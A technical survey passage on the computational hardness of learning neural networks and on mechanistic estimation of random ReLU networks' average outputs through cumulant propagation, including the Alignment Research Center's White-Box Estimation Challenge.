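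This freedom in choosing h makes it hard to base lower bounds on NP-hardness. If the learner had to output a small network, we could choose examples that some small network fits only when a given formula is satisfiable. But an unrestricted learner may fit them with another function, so we can't infer from the fit whether the formula is satisfiable. When D is fixed, we can't choose the inputs either. Daniely and Vardi (2021) point out in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that all known lower bounds for unrestricted learners depend on assumptions from cryptography or average-case complexity.

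The proofs rely on the fact that no hypothesis can predict independent coin flips. If efficient algorithms can't distinguish a network's outputs from coin flips, they can't learn the network. The inputs come from D, and the network itself comes from a samplable distribution, constructed by hiding a random secret in its weights. Although the theorems usually refer to a whole class of networks, they establish hardness on average over networks drawn this way.

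### From a pseudorandom string to a network

Daniely and Vardi start from a pseudorandom generator that Goldreich proposed in 2000. Its seed is a secret string of n bits. To produce one output bit, the generator picks a random list of k different positions and applies a fixed function P to the secret's bits at those positions. The lists are public. They assume that for every constant c there are a constant k and a function P for which no efficient algorithm distinguishes n^c output bits from coin flips with an advantage above 1/3. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett proposed a candidate for P. To produce n² bits, P could XOR ten secret bits with the majority value of 73 others.

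To turn the generator into a learning problem, we encode each list as k blocks of n bits. The j-th block has a 0 at the position given by the list's j-th entry and 1s everywhere else. With n = 4, the list (3, 2) becomes 1101 1011.

The network has one hidden unit for each k-bit pattern on which P equals 1. The unit returns 1 if the selected secret bits match its pattern and 0 otherwise. Suppose the secret is 1011 and P is the XOR of two bits, which is insecure but shows the construction. For the pattern 10, the first listed position must not be 2, where the secret has a 0, and the second must not be 1, 3 or 4, where it has a 1. So bit 2 of the first block and bits 1, 3 and 4 of the second must all be 1. The unit computes

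ReLU(the sum of these four bits − 3).

On the input 1101 1011, the four bits that the unit adds are all 1, and it returns 1. The unit for the pattern 01 adds the other four bits, which sum to 2, and returns 0. The network adds the units' outputs and returns 1, which is the XOR of the secret's third and second bits. At most one unit is active on any input, so one hidden layer is enough.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn such networks. Given the lists and a string of bits, we could run it on most of the list-bit pairs and test its hypothesis on the rest. If the bits came from the generator, a network in the class fits every pair, so the hypothesis would err on about 10% of the test pairs or fewer. If the bits were coin flips, any hypothesis would err on about half. Checking whether the error rate is below 20% would therefore distinguish the generator's bits from coin flips, which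 breaks the generator.

The theorem covers networks whose number of hidden units grows with n, however slowly. But the constants are enormous. The candidate with 83 bits needs 2⁸² (about 5·10²⁴) hidden units.

### Gaussian inputs

The inputs in this argument are bit strings in a special format. For Gaussian inputs, Daniely and Vardi developed a conversion that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, describe and improve. Let f be a network that is hard to learn on uniformly random bits. We would like to apply f to the signs of a Gaussian vector z, but the sign function jumps at zero and a ReLU network is continuous. The conversion uses two continuous functions instead:

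- a ramp r(t), which rises from 0 to 1 between −δ and δ and equals the correct bit elsewhere;
- a penalty b(t), which is 0 when |t| is at least 2δ and large when |t| is at most δ.

The new network is g(z) = ReLU(f(r(z)) − Σ b(zⱼ)), where the ramp r acts on each coordinate separately. If any coordinate is within δ of zero, the penalty Σ b(zⱼ) makes the output 0. Otherwise, r maps every coordinate to an exact bit.

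An example (x, y) for f is easy to convert into one for g. We draw the absolute values of d independent Gaussians and negate the j-th one if xⱼ = 0. The result z is a standard Gaussian vector, and its label is ReLU(y − Σ b(zⱼ)), which we can compute without knowing f. With 100 coordinates and δ = 0.001, the penalty affects only about 15% of inputs, so a good hypothesis for g also predicts f.

Daniely and Vardi used this approach to prove a hardness result for networks with three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers to two, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. This problem resembles learning with errors but replaces the random error with rounding, so the label is a fixed function of the input. In the earlier example with modulus 17, the secret (3, 5) and the list (2, 7) gave 7. We could round 7/17 to the nearest quarter and publish 1/2. Cryptographers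 have proposed encryption schemes based on learning with rounding, but for the parameters needed here, nobody has derived its hardness from that of learning with errors.

Chen and colleagues also proved that some networks of constant depth are hard to learn even if the learner can request the output on any input, provided that a standard cryptographic problem such as learning with errors is hard. These networks compute pseudorandom functions, whose values look random even to someone who chooses the inputs. But an efficient algorithm that makes such requests can learn networks with one hidden layer.

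### Statistical queries

Some lower bounds require no unproven assumption because they apply only to a restricted class of algorithms. In the statistical query model, the learner submits a tolerance τ and a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. It receives some number within τ of E[φ(x, f(x))] rather than individual examples. An efficient learner makes polynomially many queries, each with 1/τ at most polynomial. A correlational query has the form y·φ(x).

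Gradient descent fits this model when it computes the gradient over the whole input distribution. For a model h with squared error, the gradient with respect to the weights is

E[2(h(x) − y)∇h(x)].

The only part that depends on the unknown function is E[y∇h(x)], which the learner can obtain from correlational queries.

Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that parity functions are hard to learn in this model. A parity function χ_S returns 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones among the bits in a set S is even or odd. Since y is 1 or −1, we can write any query as a(x) + y·b(x), with b between −1 and 1. The exact answer is E[a(x)] + E[b(x)χ_S(x)]. Over all 2^d sets S, the squares of the second terms add up to E[b(x)²], which is at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets have a second term larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, E[a(x)] is an acceptable answer, and the learner can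 conclude from it only that S is not one of those exceptions. With d = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, each query rules out at most 10¹² of about 10³⁰ parities, so a learner needs about 10¹⁸ queries.

But Gaussian elimination finds S from slightly more than 100 individual examples without noise. The model excludes this method, which needs exact examples. It also excludes lattice methods and, strictly speaking, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues extended the lower bounds to stochastic gradient descent with limits on its precision and on the number of examples per step.

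The model can also understate the difficulty of learning, because it counts queries and ignores the time needed to evaluate them. Suppose a class contains 2¹⁰⁰ real-valued functions, any two of which agree with probability zero on a random input. A learner can ask how often y equals g(x) for at least one g in a given half of the class. The answer is 1 if the unknown function is in that half and 0 if it isn't, so 100 such queries identify the function. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes pointed out this loophole in 2019, and many researchers concluded that lower bounds for general statistical queries required noisy labels. Chen and colleagues avoided the loophole by using networks that agree with one another on a noticeable fraction of inputs. They proved that learning networks with two hidden layers takes more than any polynomial number of queries.

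### One hidden layer

How hard it is to learn a network with one hidden layer depends on the signs of the output weights and on noise. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a lower bound of d^(Ω(k)) for networks with d inputs, k hidden units and output weights of both signs. The bound applies to algorithms that use correlational queries, and so to gradient descent with squared error.

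Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) later gave a bound against all efficient algorithms in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Their networks compute a zigzag wave along a secret direction w. With 10,000 inputs, the wave completes at least 200 periods each time w·x increases by 1. Since w·x is nearly always between −4 and 4, the network needs about 1,600 periods, and so about 3,200 hidden units. Each label includes a small amount of Gaussian noise. Even a slight error in the estimate of w makes predictions useless.

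An efficient algorithm that predicted such networks noticeably better than the constant E[f(x)] does would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst-case lattice problem behind learning with errors. The proof depends on the noise, and lattice methods can learn a single cosine wave when the noise is exponentially small. It is still unknown whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for noise-free networks with weights of both signs and no biases.

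Narrow networks are easier to learn. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning networks with any constant number k of hidden units under Gaussian inputs, whatever the signs of the output weights. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) reduced the time to (dk/ε)^(O(k)), where d is the input dimension and ε is the target error. This has the same form as the lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms.

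When all the output weights are positive, the exponential dependence on k disappears. The table gives the running times of successive algorithms.

| Year | Time to learn a positive sum of k ReLU units |
|---|---|
| 2020 | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)) |
| 2020 | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(log² k)) |
| 2025 | poly(d, k)·2^(poly(1/ε)) |
| 2026 | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |

The last result comes from Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*. Let the unknown function be Σ βᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), where each wᵢ has length 1 and each βᵢ is positive. For a random direction u, the algorithm uses the examples to estimate a matrix proportional to

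Σ βᵢ|wᵢ·u|^(2p) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

If u happens to be twice as strongly aligned with w₁ as with the other vectors, taking 2p = 20 multiplies the first term's size relative to the others by about a million. The matrix's leading eigenvector then points almost along w₁. The algorithm tries many directions u, repeatedly improves the resulting vectors and discards those that match no hidden unit.

If some βᵢ were negative, the terms could cancel. The algorithm also needs only correlational queries, so the d^(Ω(k)) bound prevents extending it directly to coefficients of both signs. Zheng (2026) published essentially the same result in the same month, along with a version for arbitrary labels, in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*.

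### Networks with random weights

The lower bounds so far use networks with carefully constructed weights. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) gives a conditional lower bound for random weights. The networks have n inputs, about log² n hidden units, and independent Gaussian weights in the first layer. The result assumes that for every constant c there is a clause length K for which no efficient algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas with n^c clauses. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns most of these networks under every input distribution.

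The weights are random, but an adversary then chooses the input distribution and may base that choice on the weights. The theorem is therefore average-case over networks and worst-case over input distributions, and it does not apply to Gaussian inputs. With Gaussian inputs and fewer hidden units than input dimensions, random weight vectors are almost always linearly independent, as several efficient learning algorithms require.

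Deeper networks are less well understood. According to *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023), adding a small amount of random noise to the weights of a depth-3 network does not make learning easy under Gaussian inputs. This result is a smoothed version of the lower bound. The paper left open whether an efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks with fully random weights under Gaussian inputs.

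### Why gradient descent succeeds in practice

None of these theorems implies that gradient descent fails on the problems people train networks to solve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about a related cryptographic lower bound, whose hard inputs are not distributed like natural images or language. The theorems do rule out any explanation of gradient descent's success that would apply equally to every function a network can compute.

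Learning may be easier when parts of a problem are informative on their own, as they often are in practice. For example, the majority of 101 random bits agrees with any one of them about 54% of the time, which a learner can detect from a few thousand examples. By contrast, the parity of the same bits is independent of any 100 of them, so a learner that has found only some of the relevant bits gets no sign of progress.

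Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied whether this difficulty causes gradient descent to get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error. They used tree tensor networks, a simplified type of model that can represent parity. They proved that when the target is a function the model can represent, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for the function it computes is a global minimum.

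The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the error is nearly flat but some path still leads downwards. For the parity of n bits, there is a saddle point where the error falls no faster than the distance moved to the power n/2. With n = 40, moving a distance of 0.1 would reduce the error by on the order of 10⁻²⁰. These results show that a function can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, but because they are for a simplified model, they don't explain why ordinary networks learn practical functions easily.

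### Predicting a function and estimating its mean

A good hypothesis h also gives a good estimate of the mean, because E[h(x)] differs from E[f(x)] by at most √ε. But the mean can be easy to estimate even when a good hypothesis is hard to find. The outputs of Li and colleagues' zigzag networks nearly always lie between −1 and 1, so about 106,000 examples are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. Efficient algorithms can therefore find the best constant prediction for these networks, but under the lattice assumption they can't predict the outputs noticeably better than that.

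The number of examples needed to estimate the mean may not depend on the size of the network. For a positive sum of ReLU units with total output weight B, the earlier formula for one hidden layer gives a mean of B/√(2π), and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the mean square is at most B²/2. The variance is then at most π − 1 times the square of the mean. About 21,400 examples are therefore enough for a standard error of 1% of the mean, whatever the number of inputs or hidden units.

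Hardness of learning therefore does not imply that a network's average output is hard to estimate. The lower bounds also hold only when the learner cannot see the weights. A learner who can read them already has a perfect hypothesis, the network itself, but computing the network's exact mean output can still be #P-hard.

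## Estimating random networks from their weights

Anyone who can read a network's weights can sometimes calculate its average output without running it. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and no biases, and its input is a pair of independent standard Gaussians x₁ and x₂. Its two hidden units have weights (3, 4) and (1, 0), and its output weights are 1 and −2. The weight vectors have lengths 5 and 1, so by the earlier formula Σ aⱼ|wⱼ|/√(2π) the network's expected output is

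(1·5 − 2·1)/√(2π) = 3/√(2π) ≈ 1.197.

Monte Carlo sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to reach a standard error of 0.001.

The calculation stops working at a second hidden layer. Let u = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) be the input to a unit in that layer. The mean of ReLU(u) depends on the whole distribution of u, and so far we know only that its mean is 1.197. If u were Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, we could use the formula

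E[ReLU(u)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The variance of u is 6.29, so the formula gives 1.71. But u is exactly zero on 35% of inputs, those that switch off both units in the first layer, and a Gaussian has no such spike. The true mean of ReLU(u) is (3 + √17)/(2√(2π)), or about 1.42.

We can find the true value here because u is linear in each of a few sectors of the plane, so we can integrate over them one by one. A network with hundreds of inputs and several layers has far too many such regions to list. But if the network is wide and its weights are random, the Gaussian formula is much more accurate than it is here, because each unit sums hundreds of small, weakly dependent terms. The methods of Wu and colleagues start from this approximation and correct it systematically.

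### The random networks

The networks have L hidden layers of n units each, n inputs, n outputs and no biases. Every weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This variance keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer, since ReLU removes about half of their mean square. The input x is a vector of standard Gaussians. An algorithm reads the weights of one network M and estimates the mean of each output, E[M(x)]. Its score is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over many random networks.

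The problem would be trivial if we averaged over the weights first. A weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected output, averaged over networks, is zero. The expected output of a particular network is usually not zero, and the algorithm has to estimate it from the weights. Wu and colleagues point out that most theory about wide random networks instead fixes the input and studies how the output varies with the weights.

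They call their estimates mechanistic, meaning that they deduce the average from the weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The term has no formal definition yet.

### Cumulants

The method works through the network layer by layer, approximating each layer's distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the mean of the product of their deviations from their means. Higher-order cumulants subtract what the lower orders account for. For example, the fourth cumulant of a variable X with mean zero is E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])². All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

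In a wide random network these corrections are small. For example, if a unit adds up 256 independent rectified Gaussians, each multiplied by √(2/256) with a random sign, the sum has a variance of 0.68. Each rectified Gaussian has a third cumulant of 0.33, but the sum multiplies this by the cube of its small weight, and the random signs make the terms mostly cancel, so the third cumulant of the sum is typically only about 0.004. In a real network the terms depend on one another, so the method has to track cumulants that involve several units at once.

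### Propagating means and covariances

The method, cumulant propagation, keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2, it keeps a vector of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and works as follows:

- It starts with μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, which describe the input exactly.
- At a weight matrix W, it replaces μ by Wμ and Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
- At a layer of ReLU units, it treats each unit's input as a Gaussian Yᵢ with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ. The unit's new mean is E[ReLU(Yᵢ)], and its new variance is E[ReLU(Yᵢ)²] minus the square of that mean. The new covariance of units i and j is Σᵢⱼ·Pr[Yᵢ > 0]·Pr[Yⱼ > 0].
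- After the last weight matrix, it returns μ.

In the small example, the inputs to the two first-layer units have covariance 3, and each is positive with probability 1/2. The method therefore gives their outputs a covariance of 0.75, but the true value is 0.90. It then calculates a variance of 6.88 for u and a mean of 1.75 for ReLU(u), which is 23% too high. A layer of two units is much too narrow for this approximation.

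### Hermite expansions and higher orders

The rule for covariances is the first term of a series. The Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. Written in terms of them, the rectifier is

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

Suppose two units receive standard Gaussian inputs with covariance c. Only matching terms of the two expansions contribute to the covariance of the outputs, which is

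c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

In a random network, the covariance of two different units is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so dropping the second term adds little error, and the error shrinks as the network gets wider.

For larger K, the method also stores a table of third-order cumulants, one for each triple of units, and so on up to order K. A weight matrix multiplies each table along each index in turn. At the ReLU units, Wu and colleagues write each new cumulant as a sum of products of old cumulants and Hermite coefficients. The method leaves out terms that become negligible as the width grows.

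The simplest of these terms corrects a unit's mean for the asymmetry of its input. For a unit whose input u has mean μ, variance σ² and third cumulant κ₃, it is

−κ₃·μ·p(0)/(6σ²),

where p is the density of the matching Gaussian. In the small example κ₃ is about 23, and the correction lowers the estimate based on the true variance from 1.71 to 1.61. The fourth and higher cumulants, along with other neglected terms, account for the remaining distance to 1.42.

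Storage and time grow quickly with K. At width n = 256, the table has 65,536 entries for K = 2, about 17 million for K = 3 and 4.3 billion for K = 4. Multiplying it by a weight matrix takes about n^(K+1) operations.

### Cumulants with repeated units

The series is a poor approximation when the two units are the same, and c is therefore 1. For a rectified standard Gaussian, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. This 27% error is the same at every width. The K = 2 method therefore calculates each variance separately, from a one-dimensional integral.

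At higher orders, similar errors affect every cumulant in which a unit appears more than once. Wu and colleagues avoid these errors by expanding powers of the activation function, such as ReLU(z)², as well as the function itself. These expansions give cumulants of powers of the outputs, which the method uses to recover the ordinary cumulants.

Odd values of K need another correction. With K = 1 the method would track only means, but a unit in the next layer has a variance of about Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), where Xⱼ is the output of unit j. The n terms of this sum are positive, so they cannot cancel. The method therefore also tracks one more number for each layer, its total variance. With K = 3, this number is a similar sum of fourth-order cumulants.

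Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with four hidden layers. Without these two corrections, its mean squared error stopped falling as the width grew, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. With them, the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K once the networks were wide enough.

### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about running time. In both, the number of hidden layers is fixed and the width n tends to infinity. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the activation functions are polynomials. The target mean squared error is ε², up to a constant factor, and ε may not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

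| Method | Time | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | n²/ε² | none |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² | none |
| Factorized cumulant propagation | n/ε² | ε² is at most a constant times 1/n² |

Sampling takes 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each. The time for the basic method depends on K being a whole number. At order K, the method has a mean squared error of about 1/n^K and takes about n^(K+1) steps.

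If n = 1,000 and we ignore constants, K = 2 is enough for a target mean squared error of exactly one in a million, and the method takes 10⁹ steps, compared with 10¹² for sampling. If the target is slightly stricter, the method needs K = 3 and takes 10¹² steps, so it is no faster than sampling. The first theorem covers every target, so it can show only that the method matches sampling.

For K of at least 3, the factorized version removes this penalty. It stores the order-K cumulants in a compressed form with about n^(K−1) numbers, and each step of the algorithm preserves that form. This saves a factor of n in time without changing the answer. For the stricter target, K = 3 then takes about 10⁹ steps. Compression doesn't help at K = 2, which is why the second theorem applies only to small ε.

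Neither theorem covers ReLU, which is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues expect the proofs can be extended. The constants also depend on the depth. At K = 3, the largest term in the operation count is (7/3)n⁴L for the basic version and 30n³L² for the factorized one. With four hidden layers of width 256, these terms are about 40 billion and 8 billion operations. Because its term grows with L², the factorized version is slower than the basic one in networks that are deep enough for their width.

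### An average over networks

The error in both theorems is a mean over random networks, so the method is an error-prone heuristic. If the mean squared error is at most ε², then by Markov's inequality the estimate is off by more than 10ε for at most 1% of networks, but the output does not identify which ones.

A user could compare the estimate with a Monte Carlo estimate for the same network. With N runs, this would reveal errors larger than about 1/√N, but the method is most useful at accuracies where sampling takes too much compute. An errorless version would have to give a valid bound for each network, as sound verification tools do for small networks.

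Computing exact expected outputs is #P-hard in the worst case. This does not conflict with the theorems, which are about weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The theorems therefore give no guarantee for weights that someone has chosen or trained.

### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They obtained the true averages from about 17 billion runs of each network. To compare how much computation the methods used, they counted each method's floating-point operations (additions and multiplications).

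At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the methods did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The second theorem implies that they would outperform sampling again if the networks were wide enough. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with more evenly spread ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

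The losses at greater depth fit a conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Doubling the depth would multiply the error by 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4, and the measured errors grew at roughly these rates. The error of sampling, for a given number of runs, does not increase with depth.

Networks with two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. But the main experiments used only five random networks per configuration, so they could easily have missed a failure that affects one network in a hundred.

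The methods did less well in wall-clock time. They still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that they often lose to it. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the kind of feedforward network described here.) The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. A cumulant table also contains each value several times, and the code does not exploit this, so it repeats work that the operation counts leave out. The reported gains therefore assume an efficient implementation, which nobody has written yet.

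### Rare events and training

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues took a network with four hidden layers and replaced its last ReLU layer with a threshold function. Each unit in that layer returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability that its input exceeds 3. They used the factorized method with K = 3, which takes about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

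With that many runs, sampling is worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million. Sampling would need roughly six million runs to do as well. Cumulant propagation stayed more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method was much better than always answering zero.

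One alternative used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of each unit's input, then calculated the probability as if the input were Gaussian. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another also estimated the third cumulant by sampling and did better, but not as well as calculating the cumulants from the weights. Small departures from a Gaussian can change a tail probability by a large factor while barely affecting the mean.

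Since the estimates vary smoothly with the weights, they can also replace sampling in training. Wu and colleagues trained a small student network, with hidden layers of width 8, to imitate a random teacher of width 16. They placed the two networks side by side and treated them as one, so that covariance propagation gave the means, variances and covariances of both sets of outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the expected squared difference is

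E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Gradient descent on this estimate worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar number of operations per step. This may be because training makes the student's weights less random, so the theorems' conditions no longer hold. It may also be because random sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, whereas cumulant propagation errors may push in the same direction at every step.

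### Deduction and projection

Cumulant propagation alternates between two operations. It works out how a layer changes the distribution, then discards the details that matter least, so that the description doesn't grow without limit. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls any method of this kind a deduction–projection estimator and applies the idea to averages of the form

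E[F(c₁, x)·F(c₂, x)·…·F(c_k, x)],

where x is random and c₁, …, c_k are random parameters that the estimator can read. Three problems have this form:

- The probability that a Gaussian vector x lies in all of k random half-spaces. This is also the probability that all k units in a network's first layer are active.
- The fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, where each factor is 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise.
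- The permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, divided by n!. Here x is a random way to match rows with columns, and each factor is one of the matched entries.

The 3-SAT formula from the beginning of the report shows how such an estimator works. Write 1 for true and −1 for false. The clause (x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) then equals

7/8 + (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/8,

and (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR x₄) equals

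7/8 + (−x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₄ − x₂x₄ − x₁x₂x₄)/8.

When we multiply these and average over random assignments, only terms that occur in both contribute. The constants give 49/64, x₁ and x₂ give −1/64 each, and x₁x₂ gives +1/64. The total is 48/64, or 3/4, which is the true fraction.

With thousands of clauses, the product has too many terms to store, so the estimator must drop some after each multiplication. If it keeps only constants, it gets 49/64 for this formula. If it also keeps single variables, it gets 47/64. Both answers are off by 1/64, so keeping single variables doesn't help here. But averaged over all the ways to negate the two shared variables, it reduces the mean squared error to a third. As with random networks, the estimator improves on average but may not improve on a particular instance.

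Which terms to keep depends on the clauses still to come. A random clause on 1,000 variables contains a given variable with probability 0.3%, but a given pair of variables with probability about 0.0006%. Terms with few variables are therefore much more likely to have a match in later clauses.

The general version of this rule estimates E[f(x)g(x)], averaged over x, where g is the product of the factors so far and f is the product of the remaining ones, whose distribution is known. It computes the eigenfunctions of the kernel E[f(x)f(y)], averaged over the random parameters in f, and keeps only the part of g that lies along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If g has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error from this step is at most the largest eigenvalue left out.

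This approach roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and random 3-SAT. It does worse relative to sampling for permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. Lipton's reduction concerns exact values, so it does not explain this difficulty.

If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, a mechanistic estimator can match sampling trivially by always answering zero. The products for different matchings are uncorrelated, so their average over all n! matchings has a mean square of 1/n!. For n = 20 that is about 4·10⁻¹⁹, which is a smaller mean squared error than any feasible amount of sampling would give.

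For 3-SAT, the Alignment Research Center also describes a random-walk algorithm that needs weaker assumptions. An adversary may choose the sizes of the coefficients in each factor, as long as their signs are random, so the guarantee is partly worst-case and partly average-case.

### Doing strictly better than sampling

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjectured the matching sampling principle, which holds that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For a time, researchers at the Alignment Research Center hoped for a slightly stronger result, that an estimator's mean squared errors at budgets equivalent to 1, 2, 3 and more runs would have a finite sum. For sampling, these errors are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum is infinite. The sum is finite for an estimator that beats sampling by a little more than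 a logarithmic factor.

In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report finding mechanistic estimators with finite cumulative squared error for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula with a fixed number of variables per clause, and a type of large sum over the entries of random tensors. They had conjectured that such an estimator always exists, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample covers only estimators that make a limited number of queries to the process, and ruling out every efficient estimator may also require a hardness assumption. They consider the general conjecture very likely false.

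They wanted a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". If strict improvement on sampling had always been possible, researchers could have searched for estimators that achieved this and hoped that they would be mechanistic. Even without the counterexample, the substitute would have been imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the process on chosen inputs, often have a finite sum too. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle itself.

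### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, opened the problem to outsiders through a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean output of each unit. The ranking depends on the mean squared error in the final layer, with a bonus for using fewer operations than permitted. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling, and encourages entrants to use language models.

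| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8·10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7·10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2·10¹² |

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. In the warm-up round, the leading entries appeared to combine variants of third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks that took the estimated cumulants as input. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the next round would use networks four times deeper.

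The prediction failed at that depth. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers therefore chose wider and shallower networks for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

This change lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which would reduce the conjectured error of (L/n)^K by a factor of 512 for K = 3. The accuracy of plain sampling barely changed, since both budgets allow about 65,000 runs of a network. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October 2026.

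Participants' own reports describe how the Phase 1 methods did better than sampling inputs at random. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread directions and reported a score 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference, partly because the entry multiplied matrices with fewer operations.

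jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model. One team improved third-order cumulant propagation by adding a compressed description of the fourth-order cumulants, which reduced its error at layer 32 by 77%. The error was still about eight times that of a set of evenly spread directions on the same networks. The survey also notes that the organizers removed two entries from the top of the public leaderboard, whose scores no published technique could explain.

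Running a network on well-chosen directions assumes that the network behaves similarly on the directions in between, so it is not a mechanistic method. The assumption is reasonable for the mean output of a random network. But the method can easily miss a rare event confined to a small set of directions, and the contest did not test for such events.

### Deep, narrow and recurrent networks

The Phase 1 results reflect the open problem of finding a mechanistic method that provably matches sampling on random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. As these networks get wider, L/n stays constant, and so does the conjectured bound for any fixed K. Wu and colleagues believe that a method exists whose error does not grow with depth, but they have not found one.

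At a fixed width, sampling can reach any required error, however small, because more runs always reduce its error. Cumulant propagation can be refined only by raising K, which sometimes makes the estimate worse in narrow networks. The terms it neglects are small only when the network is wide, as the example with two hidden units showed.

Recurrent networks apply the same weight matrix at every step, so their unrolled layers all have the same weights, but the theorems require each layer's weights to be independent of the others. Each step also adds a layer, so a long computation has the problems of a deep network. Wu and colleagues list networks with dependent or non-Gaussian weights among their open problems.

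Cumulant propagation also starts from the exact cumulants of a Gaussian input distribution, which restricts its use. Many distributions of practical interest, such as the prompts people send to a language model, are available only as samples. Estimating their cumulants from those samples would bring back the sampling error that the method is designed to avoid.

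## Estimating rare outputs of trained language models

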